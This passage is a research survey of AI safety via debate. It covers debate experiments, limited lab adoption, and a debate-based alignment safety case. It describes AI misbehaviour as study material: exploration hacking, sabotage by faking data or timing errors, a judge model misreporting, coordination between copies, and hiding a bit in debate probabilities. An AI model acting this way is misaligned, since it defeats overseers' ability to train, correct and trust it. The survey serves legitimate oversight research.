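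On the hardest problems, the verifier also read each proof from beginning to end 64 times, rather than following a single path through the argument. If each reading independently had a 5 percent chance of catching a particular flaw, all 64 would miss it about 4 percent of the time. Repeated reading is practical for a proof that fits in a model's memory, but not for a tree with billions of leaves.

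### Short exchanges and large trees

| Experiment | Length of the exchange | Debaters | What the judge saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Up to five rounds | Prompted | Arguments and quotations, without the text |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Opening positions and two rounds | Prompted | The problem, solution and arguments |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Three turns each | Prompted | The two claims and the arguments |
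| Jiang and colleagues | Five turns | Prompted | The question and arguments |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | A solution, a critique and sometimes a rebuttal | Trained by self-play | The problem, visible solution and arguments |
| Shao and colleagues | A proof, a critique and a critique of the critique | Trained on expert scores | The whole proof |

None of these exchanges broke a claim into subclaims and continued down to a leaf. Guan and Hou's debates did, but their models hardly learned to play. Where the judge saw a complete solution, Bob's critique helped the judge read it but did not replace reading it. Such experiments can show that debate helps a judge, but not that a verdict on one path can substitute for a verdict on a whole tree.

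The studies with hidden stories come somewhat closer to testing debate as a substitute for a full search, because the judge read a few quotations instead of thousands of words. But a person can read 8,000 words in about half an hour, and a debater can go straight to the relevant sentence without any intermediate claims.

To test the larger claim, researchers would have to make the arguments deeper while keeping the amount the judge reads about the same, then see whether the verdicts stay accurate. The Google DeepMind experiment provides a small piece of such evidence, since adding a rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge. But the rebuttal added only one turn, and the judge could read the whole visible solution.

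### Use by leading laboratories

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any leading laboratory uses debate to train the models it releases. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using oversight protocols like debate in production. Lechner and colleagues say that debate has been part of training pipelines, but don't name any. DeepSeek's proof training would count only under a broad definition of debate. Laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so some may use debate without saying so.

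The expense of training may discourage the use of debate. In Google DeepMind's experiment, training with debate took more steps to reach peak performance than training with a judge alone. The team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write better solutions. Michael said in 2024 that debate would probably need as much investment as laboratories already put into training on human ratings before it could compete. The Google DeepMind team plans to try tasks without automatic checks next, where debate would be most useful but a judge may also find persuasive nonsense harder to recognise.

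## A safety case that relies on trained debaters

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to make such a case for a model trained by debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

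The imagined system does research inside an AI company. One copy advises staff but can't run code, and another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the datacentre copy a question, and it spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main worry is that this copy sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

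The argument has four claims:

1. The debate game rewards correct answers, so debaters near its equilibrium rarely give wrong ones.
2. Training has brought the debaters near that equilibrium.
3. Continued training keeps errors rare after deployment.
4. Errors that rare can't add up to unacceptable harm.

### Whether the game rewards correct answers

Debate is meant for questions without known answers, so developers can't check the first claim against an answer key. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process, *M*, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every leaf. *M* is the full search that a single path is supposed to replace. The claim is then that trained debaters give nearly the same answers as *M* and that *M*'s answers are mostly true.

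A mathematical proof would establish the first part. Buhl and colleagues expected prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to provide one, but that protocol is useful only for stable arguments. They had no evidence that arguments in AI research are stable, and left that box in their diagram empty. A protocol that doesn't need stability would solve this problem, as would a way to make unstable arguments stable.

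The second part can fail even though *M* searches everything. A researcher's sense of which experiment is promising may come from long experience that no set of subclaims can convey, which limits the questions debate can answer. A worse failure is a false claim that survives the full search. In the earlier debate about primes, Alice counted 5 twice by changing what "between 5 and 10" meant. Judges who each see one leaf could accept every step of her argument, so reading all the leaves wouldn't expose the trick. Questioning saved copies of Alice would expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include this. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine the two.

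### Judges who share a mistake

*M* is also only as good as the human answers at its leaves. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but not systematic ones, which debaters can learn to exploit. The model that simulates the judges can add errors, and might deliberately misreport human opinion to help the debaters.

They would test the human judges with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are known. To test the simulation, they would look for evidence that the judge model is incapable of strategic deception. They admit that results from mathematics may not carry over to other fields, that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable, and that a highly capable judge model might not pass the deception test. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

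In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised the problem of *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors.

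The 2018 paper suggested several remedies:

- take a majority vote among several judges
- give more weight to better judges, whom tests of reasoning or open-mindedness might identify
- change the instructions, since asking people what they know rather than what they believe can raise their scores on science tests
- train judges, or let them practise
- find out which questions people judge badly, and don't rely on debate for those

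As with the repeated tests in prover-estimator debate, voting helps only if the judges' mistakes are independent. Even then, it makes errors more likely on questions that most people get wrong. If each of five judges is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 68 percent of the time.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rhetoric can move human verdicts. Two language models accused different suspects in one of four detective stories with known culprits, making three speeches each to a person who hadn't read the story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative tactic: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to the first information they receive. The 369 judges favoured the side using the tactic by 8.6 percentage points more than they otherwise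 would have (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

Only 30 percent of the judges could say which side was using a tactic. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48 percent versus 63 percent). Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63 percent versus 41 percent). But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and differences between the stories may explain some of the gap.

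Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the 8.6 points don't estimate the effect of rhetoric in general. They also told the models which tactics to use, whereas models trained against human verdicts might discover stronger ones. The judges weighed a whole case, while in a recursive debate they would judge one small claim, which may leave less room for rhetoric. Liu and colleagues recommend testing checklists and explicit scoring criteria, which have made the decisions of court judges more consistent.

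UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up to the sketch, proposes changing the debate instead of the judges. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1 percent of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then reject up to 1 percent of all questions and can substitute his own answer if the human is asked one of them. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only with an argument that holds no matter which 1 percent of the human answers are wrong. In practice, a copy of Bob saved at the start would decide whether to reject each question, to keep his choices consistent. The judge would test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

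It is hard to decide which questions the 1 percent refers to. Suppose it refers to a million questions of the kind people normally answer, and Alice's argument uses a thousand of them. Bob can reject 10,000 questions, including every one that Alice needs, so she loses even when she is right. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection. If the 1 percent refers only to questions that come up in debates, Bob can't do this. But trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, which people get wrong much more than 1 percent of the time.

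Another commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate without knowing the right answers. One suggestion was to have larger and more expert teams answer some of the questions again. Another was to raise the share that Bob may reject until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. That would set the limit at a level that keeps the system useful, which may not be enough to make it safe.

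### A model that holds back in training

The second claim is that training has reached roughly the intended equilibrium. A proof would have to show that suitable debaters of realistic size exist, and slowing improvement would show that training has settled. Buhl and colleagues have much less evidence that it has settled at the intended equilibrium. Their evidence, which they call weak, is that a computer can efficiently find equilibria of this type in games small enough to write out as a table. Debate in ordinary language is not such a game, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained on prover-estimator debate never got close to the equilibrium.

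Training could get stuck, and the sketch has no good evidence against this. But Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They admit that ranking it first is "mostly a hunch".

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model does during training. Suppose Bob knows how to refute a false claim but doesn't want people to learn the refutation. If he used it in one debate in 100, he would be rewarded for it about 10,000 times in a million debates, and he would soon use it regularly. If he uses it in one debate in a billion, there is a 99.9 percent chance that it never comes up in those million debates. Alice keeps winning with the false claim, and both debaters' rewards level off. They aren't at equilibrium, because Bob could do better by using the refutation, but to the developers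 they appear to be. A proof that debaters are honest at equilibrium therefore doesn't apply to them.

The case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on much reward. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable one, but they list some ideas. Developers could take many samples from a model they trust and check how much reward the best one earns, or look inside the debaters for signs of why training levelled off. They could also freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward then falls sharply, she had weaknesses that training had missed, as KataGo did. Little or no fall is reassuring only if Bob is really trying, because a Bob who is hiding a refutation may go on hiding it.

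With this approach, developers wouldn't have to define or detect scheming. They would only have to show that the model is pursuing the reward as well as it can, though this helps only if the reward is right.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), published after the sketch, showed that researchers can train models to resist reinforcement learning in this way. It also showed that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they know enough about their training.

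### When a small average error is acceptable

If the first two claims hold, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases at the end of training. The third claim is that this fraction stays small in deployment, where questions may differ from those in training or the model may stop behaving as it did in training. The proposed safeguard is to keep training the model during deployment. Every answer and every action in the datacentre is debated, for example over whether it was the right next step, and developers regularly update the model on the verdicts. The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times. Developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

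Developers would have to show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model. It is also unclear what should count as one action. Because an update comes after the actions it corrects, the safeguard works only if the model can't do much damage between updates. Christiano calls such a setting *low-stakes*.

The sketch gives a formula for this. Let *L* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions between updates, and *ε′* the error rate that remains at equilibrium. Over *T* decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of

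$$Lk\sqrt{T}+L\varepsilon' T.$$

Per decision, the first term shrinks as *T* grows, but the second stays at $L\varepsilon'$. With *ε′* at 1 percent, if the worst decision wastes one day of computing, the long-run loss is one day per 100 decisions, which a company can easily absorb. But the same formula allows one catastrophe per 100 decisions if the worst decision is a catastrophe.

The fourth claim is that the agent can't do unacceptable harm at this error rate. Suppose each run in the datacentre has 1,000 actions, and an average of ten, or 1 percent, are bad. The chance of successful sabotage depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires and on whether the agent can choose when to take them.

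| Bad actions needed in one run | Chance if errors are independent | Highest chance if the agent chooses when to err |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 100% |
| 30 | about 1 in 5 million | 1 in 3 |
| 100 | practically zero | 1 in 10 |

The last column applies here because Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. An agent that averages ten bad actions per run could take 30 in every third run and none in the others. Keeping the chance of sabotage below one in 1,000 on these assumptions would require an error rate of at most three in 100,000. A limit that held within each run, rather than on average across runs, would be much more useful.

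Buhl and colleagues would study how an attack could work to estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires. They note that this number may fall as continued training makes the agent more capable. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop an agent from spreading its sabotage over several runs. The reset might not be enough, since copies of one model could coordinate without communicating if each can predict what the others will do.

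When a single action can be catastrophic, no realistic average error rate is low enough. At one error per million actions, a thousand runs of 1,000 actions each still have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. Continued training can't help either, because the first correction would come after the catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but say this would not fully solve the problem.

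### Correct answers that carry a hidden message

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a paper could pass the debates and still contain true but subtly misleading claims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) formalize a related concern as a theorem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which it is. She can choose evidence that also hints that poor maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict, but Alice has also influenced what the judge believes about the cause.

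The theorem concerns the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each step. Alice wants to reveal one hidden bit, so she raises every probability slightly if the bit is 1 and lowers it slightly if the bit is 0. If the shifts are small enough, an honest Bob has no grounds to object and the verdict hardly changes. But the steps come out as yes slightly too often or too rarely, and over a long debate this reveals the bit. The information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it reaches the full bit.

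With the constants published for that protocol, shifts of up to 0.04 percentage points are safe for Alice even in the easiest case. With shifts of that size, she needs about six million steps, ignoring constant factors. The protocol saves human judgements only in debates longer than about 20 million steps, so any debate long enough to save judgements would also give her enough steps.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to Alice's average error over many steps as well as to single probabilities. With a window of 10,000 steps, he can detect a steady shift about 100 times smaller than he could by objecting only to single probabilities, but the judge has more to check. Their guarantee covers only steady shifts. Alice could keep her average error near zero by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a prearranged pattern.

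They present this as a complement to the sketch, because the sketch's four claims are about correct answers and don't limit what else a transcript conveys. It may also weaken the fourth claim. The developers reset the datacentre so that runs can't coordinate, but the papers leave the datacentre, and an agent in a later run might read one.

### A more sceptical view from the same institute

Later work has supported parts of the sketch. The proof for prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025, and Li and colleagues have since given a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable arguments. Neither result covers exploration hacking or mistaken judges.

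In May 2026, three of the sketch's four co-authors published a more pessimistic analysis of automated safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that such research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no model is trying to sabotage it. They give two reasons why debate and similar methods may not prevent this.

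First, some leaves will still require difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small test model is to whether the next model is scheming. Experts disagree about such questions, but existing protocols assume that one person can answer them correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting up a question is still worthwhile if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

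Second, the evidence is correlated, as it was when one model wrote all the software tests. Ten papers may all conclude that a new model is safe because they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. A debate that ends at one paper won't reveal this if the judge finds that paper sound on its own terms.

Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to test new protocols on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, and on finished research projects that the models haven't seen. Researchers would have the true answers in both cases, so they could measure how often debate leads a non-expert to the right conclusion when the evidence is correlated.
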